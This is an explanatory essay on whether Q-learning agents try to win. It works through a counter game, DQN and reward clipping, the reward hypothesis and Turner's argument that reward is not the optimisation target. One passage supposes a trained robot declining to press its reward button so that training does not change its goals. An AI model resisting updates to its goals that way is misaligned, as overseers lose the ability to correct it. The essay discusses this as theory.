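# Do Q-learning agents try to win? What they optimise and whether they have goals

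## How Q-learning works and where winning enters it

Q-learning is an algorithm that uses numerical rewards to learn how good each action is in each situation. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through feedback on its own actions rather than from a list of correct answers. Christopher Watkins introduced the method in 1989. It became widely known in the 2010s, when the company DeepMind combined it with neural networks to create programs that learned a range of Atari video games and played some of them better than a skilled human.

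Anyone who watches such a program play will probably say that it is trying to win, but whether that is literally true is disputed. One view is that the program's objective is reward, and that it pursues wins only because winning brings reward. Another is that reward trains the program without becoming something the program aims at. Some philosophers argue that learning from the consequences of actions is enough to give a system goals, while others think that observers attribute goals to a system in order to predict what it will do. These views differ partly over facts and partly over words, and it is hard to tell which is which without knowing what the algorithm computes. Most of that can be shown with a game small enough to work out on paper.

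### The counter game

Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A Q-learning program moves first. Its opponent takes one or two counters with equal probability, or the last counter if only one remains.

The counter game is an instance of the general problem that Watkins and Dayan describe in *Q-Learning* (1992). At each step the program observes the state of the world, picks an action and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. In the counter game, the state is the number of counters left on the program's turn, and the actions are "take one" and "take two". The opponent counts as part of the world because its reply helps determine the next state. The reward is 1 when the program takes the last counter and 0 after every other move, including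 moves that lose.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come. Usually later rewards count for less: a discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so that the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a win on the current move would count 1 and a win on the program's next move 0.9. The counter game has no discounting (γ = 1), which works because every move removes a counter, so the game must end. The return from a game is then 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected return is the probability of winning. The two are equal only because of how the rewards were chosen.

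A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A Q-value is the learner's estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state and acting optimally afterwards. For a game this small, a person can find the correct values by working backwards from the end.

With one counter left, the program takes it and wins, so the value is 1. With two left, taking both wins (value 1), and taking one leaves the last counter for the opponent (value 0). With three left, taking two also leaves the opponent the last counter (value 0). If the program takes one instead, the opponent takes both remaining counters and wins half the time. The other half, the opponent takes one and the program takes the last counter and wins, so the value of taking one is 0.5.

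With four counters left, taking one leaves the opponent with three. The opponent must then leave two or one, and the program wins from either, so the value of taking one is 1. Taking two leaves the opponent with two, and the program gets another turn only if the opponent happens to take one, so the value is 0.5.

| Counters in the pile | Take one | Take two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
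| 2 | 1 if it were the opponent's error; here 0 | 1 |

With two counters in the pile, then, taking one has a value of 0, because the opponent cannot pass and so must take the last counter and win.

The table gives the best policy, which is to take one counter from four, one from three and two from two. A program that starts from four and follows this policy never loses. The two entries of 0.5 depend on the opponent, though. Against a perfect player both would be 0, because that player would take both counters whenever it faced two. So the table records how often a move leads to reward against this opponent, which differs slightly from how good the move is in the game.

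### The update rule

Working out those values required the rules of the game and the opponent's odds. A Q-learner has neither. It has a table of estimates, commonly all zero at the start, and after each step it changes one entry:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state that follows. max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for any action in s′, or zero if the game is over. The sum r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) is the update target, the number the Q-value moves towards. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap between the Q-value and the target the update closes.

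The rule is based on the Bellman optimality equation, which correct Q-values must satisfy. In that equation, each Q-value equals the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted best Q-value of the next state. The learner cannot compute that expectation, so it calculates the sum from the reward and next state it observed, then moves its current Q-value part of the way toward the result.

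Suppose the step size is 0.5 and every table entry starts at 0. In the first game, the program takes one counter from a pile of four and the opponent takes one, leaving two. The reward is 0 and the best entry for a pile of two is 0, so the entry for "take one from 4" stays at 0. The program then takes both counters and wins. The target is 1, so the entry for "take two from 2" rises from 0 to 0.5.

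In the second game, the program again takes one from four, the opponent takes one, and the reward is 0. But the best entry for a pile of two is now 0.5, so the target is 0.5 and "take one from 4" rises from 0 to 0.25. It rises because of the value the first game left in the table, even though the program has not yet won the second game and could still lose it with a random move. If the program wins again, "take two from 2" rises to 0.75, and a third game with the same moves raises "take one from 4" to 0.5.

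Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as credit for a reward passing back through the actions that led to it. An action that brings no immediate reward can end up with a higher value than one that does, if it leads to a larger reward later. Butlin contrasts this with supervised learning, where the feedback specifies the correct output for each input. The counter player's feedback doesn't identify "take one" as the right answer to a pile of four.

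A smaller step size gives steadier estimates but slower learning. Once the program has learned to win from one counter, the target for "take one from 3" is 1 when the opponent takes one and 0 when it takes two. With a step size of 0.5, a correct estimate of 0.5 would move to 0.75 or 0.25 on the next try, and the estimate would keep jumping as long as learning continued. The textbook chapter *Learning from Experiences* suggests a step size of 10/(9 + c), where c counts how often the learner has tried that action in that state. This gives 1 on the first try, about 0.53 on the tenth and 0.1 on the ninety-first. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge on the correct values if the step sizes shrink suitably and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely many times.

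The program will not make those endless trials if it always picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose that in its first game it takes two from four, the opponent takes one, and the program wins by taking the last counter. When the same thing happens in the second game, the estimate for "take two from 4" rises to 0.25, while "take one from 4" stays at zero. Each later loss halves the higher estimate, so it never reaches zero. The program would therefore keep taking two from four and win half its games, without ever trying to take one, which always wins.

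The usual remedy, called ε-greedy, is to act at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the highest-valued action. The random moves affect which entries the program updates, but not the target, which uses the best entry for the next state whatever the program does there. The values therefore describe best play even though the program sometimes plays at random.

### Learning without a model

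A person who fills in the table from the rules is using a model-based method. They predict which piles a move can lead to and what follows from those, then choose accordingly. Q-learning is model-free, so the program never computes what pile its move will leave. When it faces four counters, it looks up two numbers and takes the action with the larger one. The numbers reflect past games, and the program doesn't use any representation of the future to choose.

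It is unclear whether "trying" is the right word, partly because a tabular Q-learner has no component that predicts what will happen after a move. People can often say what they expect to happen when they try to do something, and a model-based program at least has a component that makes such predictions. However, the Q-learner ends up making the same moves as a planner, including a first move that is rewarded only a turn later. Someone who thinks behaviour reveals aims may not care how the program chooses those moves.

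The division is less sharp than the two names suggest. Watkins and Dayan point out that a learner can store its experiences and replay them. As the number of replays approaches infinity, this gives the same result as estimating the world's probabilities and rewards from those experiences and calculating the best actions for that estimate. Even with replay, the program still chooses by comparing stored values, without predicting what will happen next.

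### Where winning comes in

The program in *Learning from Experiences* takes as inputs a set of states, a set of actions, a discount factor and a function that gives the step size. It repeatedly picks an action, carries it out, observes the reward and the new state, and applies the update. In the chapter's example, which is not a game, the states are "healthy" and "sick", the actions are "relax" and "party", and relaxing while healthy earns a reward of 7 in the sample run. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a step size of 0.3, the value of relaxing while healthy rises from 0 to 2.1 and then to 4.07. The same code would learn the counter game if its inputs were changed.

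Winning enters through one decision that someone made outside the algorithm, which was to give the program a reward of 1 after it takes the last counter. The concept of winning appears neither in the algorithm's code nor in the table, which holds only piles, moves and numbers.

Suppose that person arranges instead for a loss to pay 1 and everything else 0. The update rule stays as it was, and the correct values become these:

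| Counters in the pile | Take one, if a loss pays 1 | Take two, if a loss pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |

The program now takes one counter from two, and two from three, so that the opponent has to pick up the last one. Both moves reverse what it learned before. From four it cannot guarantee a loss, because the opponent may leave it a single counter, which it must take. A spectator who did not know about the rewards would think it a hopeless player. Someone who knew about them might say that it was trying to lose, with as much reason as the first spectator had for saying that it was trying to win.

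### From a table to a network

The counter game needs seven table entries, but a table with a row for every possible sequence of Atari screens, each 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours, would be too large to store. It would also be useless, because the learner couldn't apply experience with one screen to another that differed by a pixel. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, which they called a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network takes in the last four frames, shrunk and turned to grey, and outputs an estimated Q-value for each available action. Each update adjusts the network's weights, rather than a single table entry, to reduce the squared gap between the estimate and the update target. The program stores its most recent million frames of experience and trains on random batches of 32, which keeps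 a run of similar screens from dominating what it learns. Its moves are all random at first, and the random share falls to a tenth over the first million frames.

The resulting programs did better than earlier learning methods on six of seven games and better than an expert human on three. On Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, DQN averaged 168 points against the expert's 31. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored 1,705 against the expert's 28,010. Mnih and colleagues attribute scores far below the expert's, like the one on Seaquest, to the need for strategies that extend over long stretches of time. A later version played 49 games, and *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that it outperformed previous machine learning methods on 43 of them, using the same network design and settings for every game. Its only inputs were the pixels,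 the available actions and the score.

DQN is connected to winning even more loosely than the counter player is. Its reward is the change in the game's score. In Pong, a simple table tennis game, that means +1 for a point won and −1 for a point conceded, with no separate reward for winning the match. Breakout has no opponent. People use "winning" at these games to mean accumulating points, which is what the training rewards.

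Rewarding the counter player for losses also has a real counterpart in Pong. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had two DQNs play each other and varied the rewards for points. The networks learned to score under competitive rewards and to keep the ball in play under cooperative ones.

### Four things called the objective

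People use "objective" to mean at least four things when discussing a program like this, and they can easily switch meanings partway through an argument.

The designer's aim is what the people who chose the reward wanted. For the counter game, they presumably wanted a program that wins, perhaps also against better players than the random one it faced in training. The program has access to this aim only through the reward.

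The return is the sum of rewards, discounted or not, and it can differ from the designer's aim even when nobody has made a mistake. Mnih and colleagues wanted and reported high scores. During training, however, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1, because the scale of scores varies so much between games. If one target is worth 10 points and another 200, the agent gets the same reward in training for hitting either. They acknowledged that this could affect performance, but accepted it so that they could use the same learning rate for every game.

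The update target is a different quantity, which the learner computes afresh at each step, partly from its own estimates. It can be far from the correct value. In the second counter game, the target for "take one from 4" was 0.5, when the correct value is 1. In DQN the target shifts as the network's weights change, whereas in supervised learning the targets are fixed before training begins. An update moves an estimate towards the target, whether that means raising or lowering it. At each step, then, Q-learning reduces a prediction error. Reward-seeking enters through the choice of the highest-valued action, both in the target and in the program's moves. In some known cases, combining this choice with error reduction fails to produce the highest return.

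The remaining question is what outcome, if any, the program's behaviour is directed at. For the counter player it might be taking the last counter, receiving the 1, or leaving the opponent with three counters. It might also be nothing, if looking up the larger of two numbers does not count as pursuing anything. All of these possibilities predict the same moves in ordinary play, so watching ordinary games cannot show which is correct. Breakout raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kumaran and Hassabis describe how DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and knocked out bricks from the back. The return explains why training favoured the tunnel, but not whether the trained network's behaviour is directed at the score, the bricks, getting the ball behind the wall, or no outcome at all.

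### The learner and the frozen policy

"The program" can also mean two things. During training, it is a learner that acts, receives rewards and updates its Q-values. Once the updates stop, it is a frozen policy, a fixed rule from states to actions. The frozen counter player doesn't need rewards, and three instructions could replace its table for every pile that offers a choice: from four take one, from three take one, from two take two. Q-values are harder to remove from a frozen DQN, because it computes them for the current screen to choose each move, but training no longer corrects them.

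The difference between the learner and the frozen policy matters for any claim about what a Q-learner is trying to do. If wins stopped producing reward, the learner's value estimates would begin to fall as it played on, and its moves might eventually change, while the frozen policy would play exactly as before. DQN shows how much the two can differ. According to Butlin, it trains separately on each game and loses its ability to play one when it trains on another. A copy of the network frozen after the first game would still play that game well, even after the learner had lost the ability. Someone who says that reward is the objective may mean the learner, which keeps adjusting to reward, but someone who watches a finished program play and says that it wants to win is talking about the frozen policy, which reward no longer changes.

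## The view that the agent's objective is expected reward

In the standard account of reinforcement learning, a Q-learner's only objective is the expected return, and winning matters only to the extent that it raises that return. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, describe the agent (whatever chooses the actions) as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives" (quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). On this account, the agent always pursues more reward, even if it never reaches the maximum.

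The case for this view combines a claim about goals with a theorem about the algorithm. The claim is Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. The theorem, by Watkins and Dayan, is that Q-learning with a table finds values that let an agent maximise that sum. If both hold, a designer can turn any goal into a reward and the algorithm can learn how to achieve it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) points out that if every goal is a matter of reward, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build intelligence in McCarthy's sense.

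### The convergence theorem

Watkins and Dayan assume a world with finitely many states and actions, in which the current state and action alone fix the average reward and the odds of each next state. The learner keeps a separate table entry for every pair of state and action. Rewards stay within fixed bounds, γ is below 1, and the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The last condition concerns the step sizes. If α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on are the step sizes at successive updates of one entry, then for every entry

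α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞  and  α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

Under these conditions every entry converges to its correct value with probability 1.

The condition on the plain sum keeps learning from stopping too early. Suppose the step sizes were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to only 1. In the counter game, the entry for "take two from 2" has a target of 1 every time, but it would level off near 0.71 no matter how many games the program played. The condition on the squares makes the noise fade. A constant step size of 0.5 violates it, so the entry for "take one from 3" would keep jumping forever. The schedule 10/(9 + c), where c counts the tries, satisfies both conditions.

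Watkins and Dayan's proof represents the learner's history as a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward, next state and step size from one step of experience. The cards lie in a stack with the oldest at the bottom, on top of one further card that lists the initial estimates. A player in some state picks an action and goes down the stack, discarding cards until one matches that state and action. The player then tosses a coin that lands heads with a probability equal to the card's step size. On tails, the player discards that card too and keeps searching. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and continues with only the cards underneath. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial estimate and stops.

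The two games that illustrated the update rule also show how this works. In both, the program took one counter from four, the opponent took one, and the program took the last two. The stack therefore holds four cards, each with a step size of 0.5. A player who faces four counters and decides to take one discards the top card, because it records a move from two, and reaches the card for the second game's opening move. If the coin lands heads, the player moves to a pile of two with the first game's cards still in the stack. Taking two there leads to the card for the first game's winning move, and a second heads wins 1. If the first toss is tails, the player continues down to the first game's opening move, which has only the initial estimates of 0 beneath it, and wins nothing. The expected winnings are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, exactly the value that the update rule gave "take one from 4".

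Watkins and Dayan prove that the table always holds the best achievable return in the card game built from the learner's experience so far. They then show that as the stack grows, the odds and average rewards in the card game approach those in the real game, because the step-size conditions make the coin tosses average over ever more cards. With discounting, rewards many moves away hardly affect the return, so the two games need to agree only over a limited number of moves. The best returns in the card game therefore approach those in the real game, and so do the values in the table.

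The counter game has no discounting, but Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end. In those tasks, the certainty of ending limits the effect of distant rewards, as γ does in discounted tasks.

This convergence guarantee is good evidence for the textbook view, at least for small worlds. Whatever estimates a learner starts with, and however it explores, it ends up with the same values as long as it keeps trying everything. Those values depend only on the rewards, the discount factor and how the world behaves. If a quantity predicts where learning ends regardless of where it began, there is a strong case for calling it the objective. The guarantee does not cover DQN, which doesn't use a table, because Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may not converge correctly without one. The other assumptions also fail in some environments, and the guarantee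 sets no limit on how long the values take to become good.

### When the highest return is the best chance of winning

In the counter game, the expected return is the probability of winning, P(win). This holds for any game that must end, if a win gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0 and there is no discounting. The same policies maximise both, so "it maximises return" and "it tries to win" describe the same play. If a loss gives −1 instead and there are no draws, the expected return is 2 × P(win) − 1, which ranks policies in the same order.

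With discounting, maximising expected return can differ from maximising the chance of winning. If γ is 0.9, a certain win on the program's twentieth move has a value of 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.135, while an even chance of winning on its third move has a value of 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.405. A program that maximises expected return will choose the even chance, and would still choose the earlier win if its probability were only 17%. When γ is above about 0.96, the certain win has the higher value than the even chance, and at 0.99 the values are 0.83 and 0.49. In the counter game, where wins come on the first or second move, a γ of 0.9 lowers some of the values but doesn't change any of the best moves.

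Discounting also leads a program to prolong a game it cannot avoid losing, which a spectator might mistake for stubbornness. If the reward for a loss is −1, a late loss lowers the discounted return less than an early one.

Draws raise a different problem, because "trying to win" doesn't specify how much a draw is worth. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and d for a draw, with no discounting. The program can take a guaranteed draw or gamble on a move that wins with probability 0.3 and otherwise loses. The gamble has an expected reward of 0.3, so it is better than the draw if d is 0, but worse if d is 0.5, as in chess scoring. Football leagues give three points for a win and one for a draw, which makes d a third, so the draw would still be slightly better. A spectator could say that a program making either choice was trying to win. The textbook view has the advantage here because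 it predicts which program will gamble.

### What DQN's reward left out

With DQN, even the game's score is not quite the objective, because Mnih and colleagues clipped positive rewards to 1 and negative rewards to −1 during training. This makes no difference in Pong, where points already count +1 or −1, but it matters a lot in Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase her. A ghost can be worth 1,600 points, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, and a pellet is worth 10. After clipping, each brings a reward of 1, so eating two pellets brings more reward than eating the most valuable ghost.

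Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude that an agent with clipped rewards maximises the frequency of rewards instead of their sum, and sometimes plays qualitatively differently as a result. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) describes the clipped reward as partly hidden from the agent, because rewards that look the same after clipping may come from very different situations.

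DQN still scored well on many games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) attributes this to the games' design, since in many Atari titles collecting as many rewards as possible, whatever their size, is a good way to get a high score. Van Hasselt and colleagues were also able to train on unclipped rewards without losing overall performance. They kept running estimates of the average and spread of the update targets, and trained the network on targets rescaled using these estimates. Whenever the estimates changed, they adjusted the network's last layer so that its predictions in the original units stayed the same.

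Reward clipping doesn't refute the textbook view, as long as the objective is taken to be the return computed from the rewards used in the update. On that view, DQN isn't trying to maximise its score in Ms. Pac-Man, because its updates use clipped rewards.

### Whether every goal can be a reward

In each of these examples, a well-chosen reward would give the designer what they want. The reward hypothesis is the much bolder claim that such a reward exists for every goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over histories and a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They work out exactly when some reward and discount would rank policies in the same way as the goal.

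Four of the conditions come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B in the same proportion with some third prospect C does not change which of them is better.
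- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A goal that meets these conditions gives every history a utility, and the better prospect is always the one with the higher expected utility. A reward then follows at once: pay the agent, at each step, whatever that step adds to the utility of the history so far. But such a reward may depend on everything that has ever happened. Q-learning needs a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, and for this Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in utility between them by a factor γ(t). In symbols,

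u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t·h is the history h with t in front of it. They prove that a Markov reward exists for a goal if and only if the goal satisfies all five conditions. Even then the discount may vary from step to step, whereas the Q-learner in the counter game has a single γ.

The goal of winning a single game satisfies independence, but a goal with a side condition may not. For example, a program might have to win as often as it can while averaging no more than ten minutes a game. Plan A wins 60% of games in ten minutes each. Plan B wins 90% but takes fifteen minutes, so it breaks the limit and A is better. Plan C wins 10% in five minutes. The program could also toss a coin before each game to choose between two plans. Mixing B and C this way wins 50% in an average of ten minutes, which is allowed, while mixing A and C wins only 35%. The mixture with B is better even though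 B alone is worse than A, so the goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show the same reversal in a more abstract example.

A risk-averse goal can violate the fifth condition. In another of their examples, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses whether to receive 0 or 1 more. If the goal is a high average total with a heavy penalty for variation, the best plan is to choose 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so that the total is always 1. No policy can do this if the current state does not record the first reward. Adding that reward to the state solves the problem.

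*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had already identified simple tasks that no Markov reward expresses when the states are given in advance. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Going left everywhere is acceptable, and so is going up everywhere, but mixing the two is not. No Markov reward expresses this task because, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves, a reward determines which actions are best in each state, and any combination of those best actions is an optimal policy. If always-left and always-up are both optimal, left and up are both best in every square, so a zigzag is optimal too.

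This also matters for games that call for bluffing. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because whenever that mixture is optimal, always playing rock is optimal too. A designer who wants unpredictable play has to get it from something other than the reward.

These failures matter little to someone who just wants the grid task done. Rewarding moves to the left produces one acceptable policy, and adding the first move's direction to the state makes the whole task expressible. The failures are a problem if the reward is supposed to be a complete statement of the goal. To check that their examples weren't unusual, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many variations on a small world, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every variation, some of the sets had no matching reward.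 The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer sets had a matching reward.

They also ran Q-learning on a task of this kind, in a grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. The acceptable policies were two extremely cautious ones which, next to the fire, head in a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. Abel and colleagues gave one learner a reward computed from those policies, and it soon settled on one of them. Another learner got the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and on average its final policy differed slightly from both. Each learner's behaviour followed its own reward, as the textbook view predicts. But the usual reward, the obvious way to write "reach the goal and avoid the fire", did not capture the task the designers had in mind.

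Of the five conditions, philosophers are most likely to reject completeness, since some values may not be comparable. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask, for example, what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They want researchers to recognise that writing down a reward forces a goal to obey all five conditions, and to consider other ways of describing goals where the conditions are too restrictive. They don't conclude that the reward hypothesis is false. The conditions usually cause little difficulty for a program that plays a board game, because wins, losses and draws are easy to rank.

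### Expressing a goal and having one

Even if the reward hypothesis were true without exception, it would imply only that a reward can express any goal, not that an agent trained on the reward has that goal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues separate the two by describing a designer, Alice, who chooses a task and then looks for a reward that will get a learner, Bob, to do it. The task is Alice's, and the set-up assumes that Bob maximises reward, so no theorem about which rewards Alice can find is evidence that he does. Bowling and colleagues make a similar division. Their result applies both to an agent's own preferences and to a designer's preferences about what a separate agent should do, and it does not establish whether a given program has preferences of its own.

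*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives reward an even smaller role, treating it as notation for a preference among policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different reward functions can express the same preference. In the counter game, a reward of 100 for a win instead of 1 would multiply every correct value by 100 without changing the preferred moves. So it makes little sense to ask whether the counter player is seeking the number 1 in particular. Abel and Ho still expect any account of goals to reduce to preferences of some kind.

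*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) derives an agent's states from its goals. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all the routes there as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass the café form a separate category. By this standard, the counter player seems poorly equipped to have goals, because a designer supplied both its reward and its list of states, and it can't change that list by learning.

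Inferring an objective from good play is also risky. The proof in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows how to make any fixed rule optimal by giving a reward of 0 for the moves the rule prescribes and −1 for all others. With a reward built this way, the return is maximised even by a vending machine, or by a program that always takes one counter and so misses a certain win whenever it faces two. The frozen counter player maximises its chance of winning, but it also maximises the return from a reward for obeying its own three instructions, and we can't tell from its moves which of these, if either, is its objective.

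Defenders of the textbook view can reply that a Q-learner, unlike a vending machine, estimates expected return and uses the estimates to act. While it learns, it keeps a table of estimates of the return from one particular reward, corrects them with each new reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. An observer doesn't have to invent the quantity after the fact. That seems to be the best reason for calling expected return the learner's objective, though it applies less well to the frozen policy, which may be nothing more than three instructions. Watkins and Dayan describe the highest Q-value in a state as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from there, though their proof uses only the number. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disagrees with the textbook view about whether such a number amounts to an aim. He holds that reward shapes what a program does without becoming its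 goal.

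## The view that reward trains the agent without becoming its aim

Turner made this case in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He had written a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, and says he used to believe the textbook description. He accepts that training on reward produces programs that collect a lot of it, but denies that they will come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

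He defines a reward optimiser as a program that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Given a choice between pizza without reward and reward without pizza, it takes the reward. The counter player's task is to take the last counter, so if it were a reward optimiser, it would choose a loss that brought reward over a win that didn't. Because the definition concerns only what a program chooses, a program can meet it without containing any representation of reward, which matters for Q-learning.

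### Reward as the cause of updates

Turner illustrates what reward does during training with the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. When the person takes a bite, the taste releases reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "the slice is in front of me and I'm hungry". Those thoughts were about pizza and friends, so the person becomes more inclined to eat pizza in similar situations. A thought like "this will set off my reward circuitry" grows stronger only if the person was already having it. Someone who often had that thought might well end up pursuing reward itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect this in general.

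He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" sounds like something pleasant that anyone would want. For example, a trainer might press a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which probably concerned rubbish and bins. Later the robot works out that the button causes the updates. Pressing the button itself would mainly make the robot press it more often, and nothing in its training has made that attractive. If the robot wants tidy rooms, it even has a reason not to press the button, since doing so might make it stop tidying.

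That last step requires a robot that already has goals and can predict how training would change them. The rest of the argument requires only that updates act on whatever the program was computing when the reward arrived.

Turner also concludes that designers should choose rewards for the sake of the program that results from training. He treats reward as a schedule of updates, whereas the reward hypothesis treats it as a statement of how good things are. Trainers already do something like this in reward shaping, where they add small rewards for steps on the way to a goal even though they don't think the steps are valuable in themselves.

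### Optimised and optimising

Part of this argument appeared three years earlier in *Utility ≠ Reward* (Vladimir Mikulik, 2019), an essay based on joint work with several other alignment researchers. It distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Manufacturers have optimised bottle caps, but a bottle cap doesn't pursue anything. Evolution optimised humans for replication, and humans have goals, but replication itself is rarely one of them. If it were, far more people would donate eggs and sperm. So we can't tell what a product pursues, or whether it pursues anything, just from what the process that made it selected for.

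Mikulik applies this to a program that learns to solve mazes and receives reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red during training. The experimenters then freeze its policy and move it to mazes with blue exits and red objects elsewhere. It might still find the exits, walk into walls, or head skilfully for a red object in every maze. A program that finds exits and one that finds red objects would have had the same reward in training, so if their aims differ, the difference must lie in their policies.

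A further argument, from timing, is that a policy chooses each action without access to the reward, which training uses only afterwards to change the policy. Mikulik concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective, because nothing can pursue what it has no direct access to. But people often pursue things they have no direct access to, such as a good mark in an exam that nobody has graded yet. They need only some representation of the mark, and *Utility ≠ Reward* allows that a policy might contain an accurate representation of the reward. The timing argument therefore shows that reward is not an input to the decision, but leaves open whether something inside the policy represents reward.

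Turner later argued that the field's vocabulary had obscured this question. Researchers call the product of reinforcement learning an "agent", and he compares doing so before anyone has looked inside it to a detective calling a suspect "the criminal". The label was already in textbooks by 1995, so it can't be based on any discovery about what deep networks learn. He recommends "policy", which means only something that maps observations to actions. Researchers could then call a policy "agentic" if they found evidence for it, for example that a network searches three moves ahead for ways to get more diamonds.

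The advice suits a frozen counter player, whose whole policy fits in three instructions, but it suits the learner less well. The word "policy" leaves out the learner's estimates and the rule that corrects them, and the textbook view relies on both.

### Whether selection favours reward-seekers

Turner gives two replies to the objection that training should produce reward-seeking programs because it keeps whatever earns reward. The first is that evolution selected for replication but did not produce creatures that care mainly about replication. The second is that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If the maze program is rewarded exactly when it reaches the exit, and the exit is the only red object, training favours exit-seeking, red-seeking and reward-seeking equally, so something else has to explain why reward-seeking would win.

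This works only while the three coincide, and critics replied that in practice they don't, because designers rarely reward exactly what they want. Suppose that in 5 mazes out of 100, reaching a lamp gives the reward instead of reaching the exit. A program that always seeks the exit scores 95, while one that goes wherever it expects reward scores 100, so training favours the second. DQN faced a mismatch like this in Ms. Pac-Man, where clipping made the reward for eating a ghost no larger than the reward for eating a pellet.

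Turner answered that a higher score is a reason to expect a result but doesn't explain how the updates would produce it. A program must somehow start making decisions by predicting reward before training can strengthen that habit. This seems right for a program that would have to discover the idea of reward. But a program can get the full 100 without the idea. A Q-learner that can tell the mazes apart would learn, one maze at a time, whether the exit or the lamp gives reward.

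Researchers also select among designs. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrow version of Turner's claim, that running a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily give a system that acts to maximise reward. It adds that the people who design these methods are trying to build systems that do. They try many designs and keep those that score well, which creates pressure towards high reward even where a single training run exerts little.

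This is a fair addition, but Turner's reply still applies, because researchers would also keep a design that scores well in some other way. Researchers may also select for a quantity that differs from the reward used in the updates, as they did with the game score for DQN.

### How far the argument reaches Q-learning

In 2023 Turner added a note saying that his essay was about policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The simplest of these is REINFORCE. Suppose it is learning the counter player's first move. It stores a preference for each action, h₁ for taking one counter and h₂ for taking two, and converts them into a probability:

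P(take one) = e^h₁ / (e^h₁ + e^h₂)

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The program takes one counter and goes on to win, for a return of 1. REINFORCE multiplies the step size, the return and one minus the probability of the chosen action. With a step size of 0.5, that gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. REINFORCE adds 0.25 to the preference for taking one counter and subtracts it from the other preference, which raises the probability of taking one to 62%. After a loss the return is 0, so the preferences don't change.

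The preferences of 0.25 and −0.25 don't estimate anything. Adding 10 to both would not change how the program plays. A program like this fits Turner's description well, since reward has changed only what it tends to do.

A Q-learner is different because it uses an estimate of future reward whenever it chooses a move based on its learned values. The reward itself still arrives only after the move, as Mikulik argues about timing, but the agent has the estimate beforehand.

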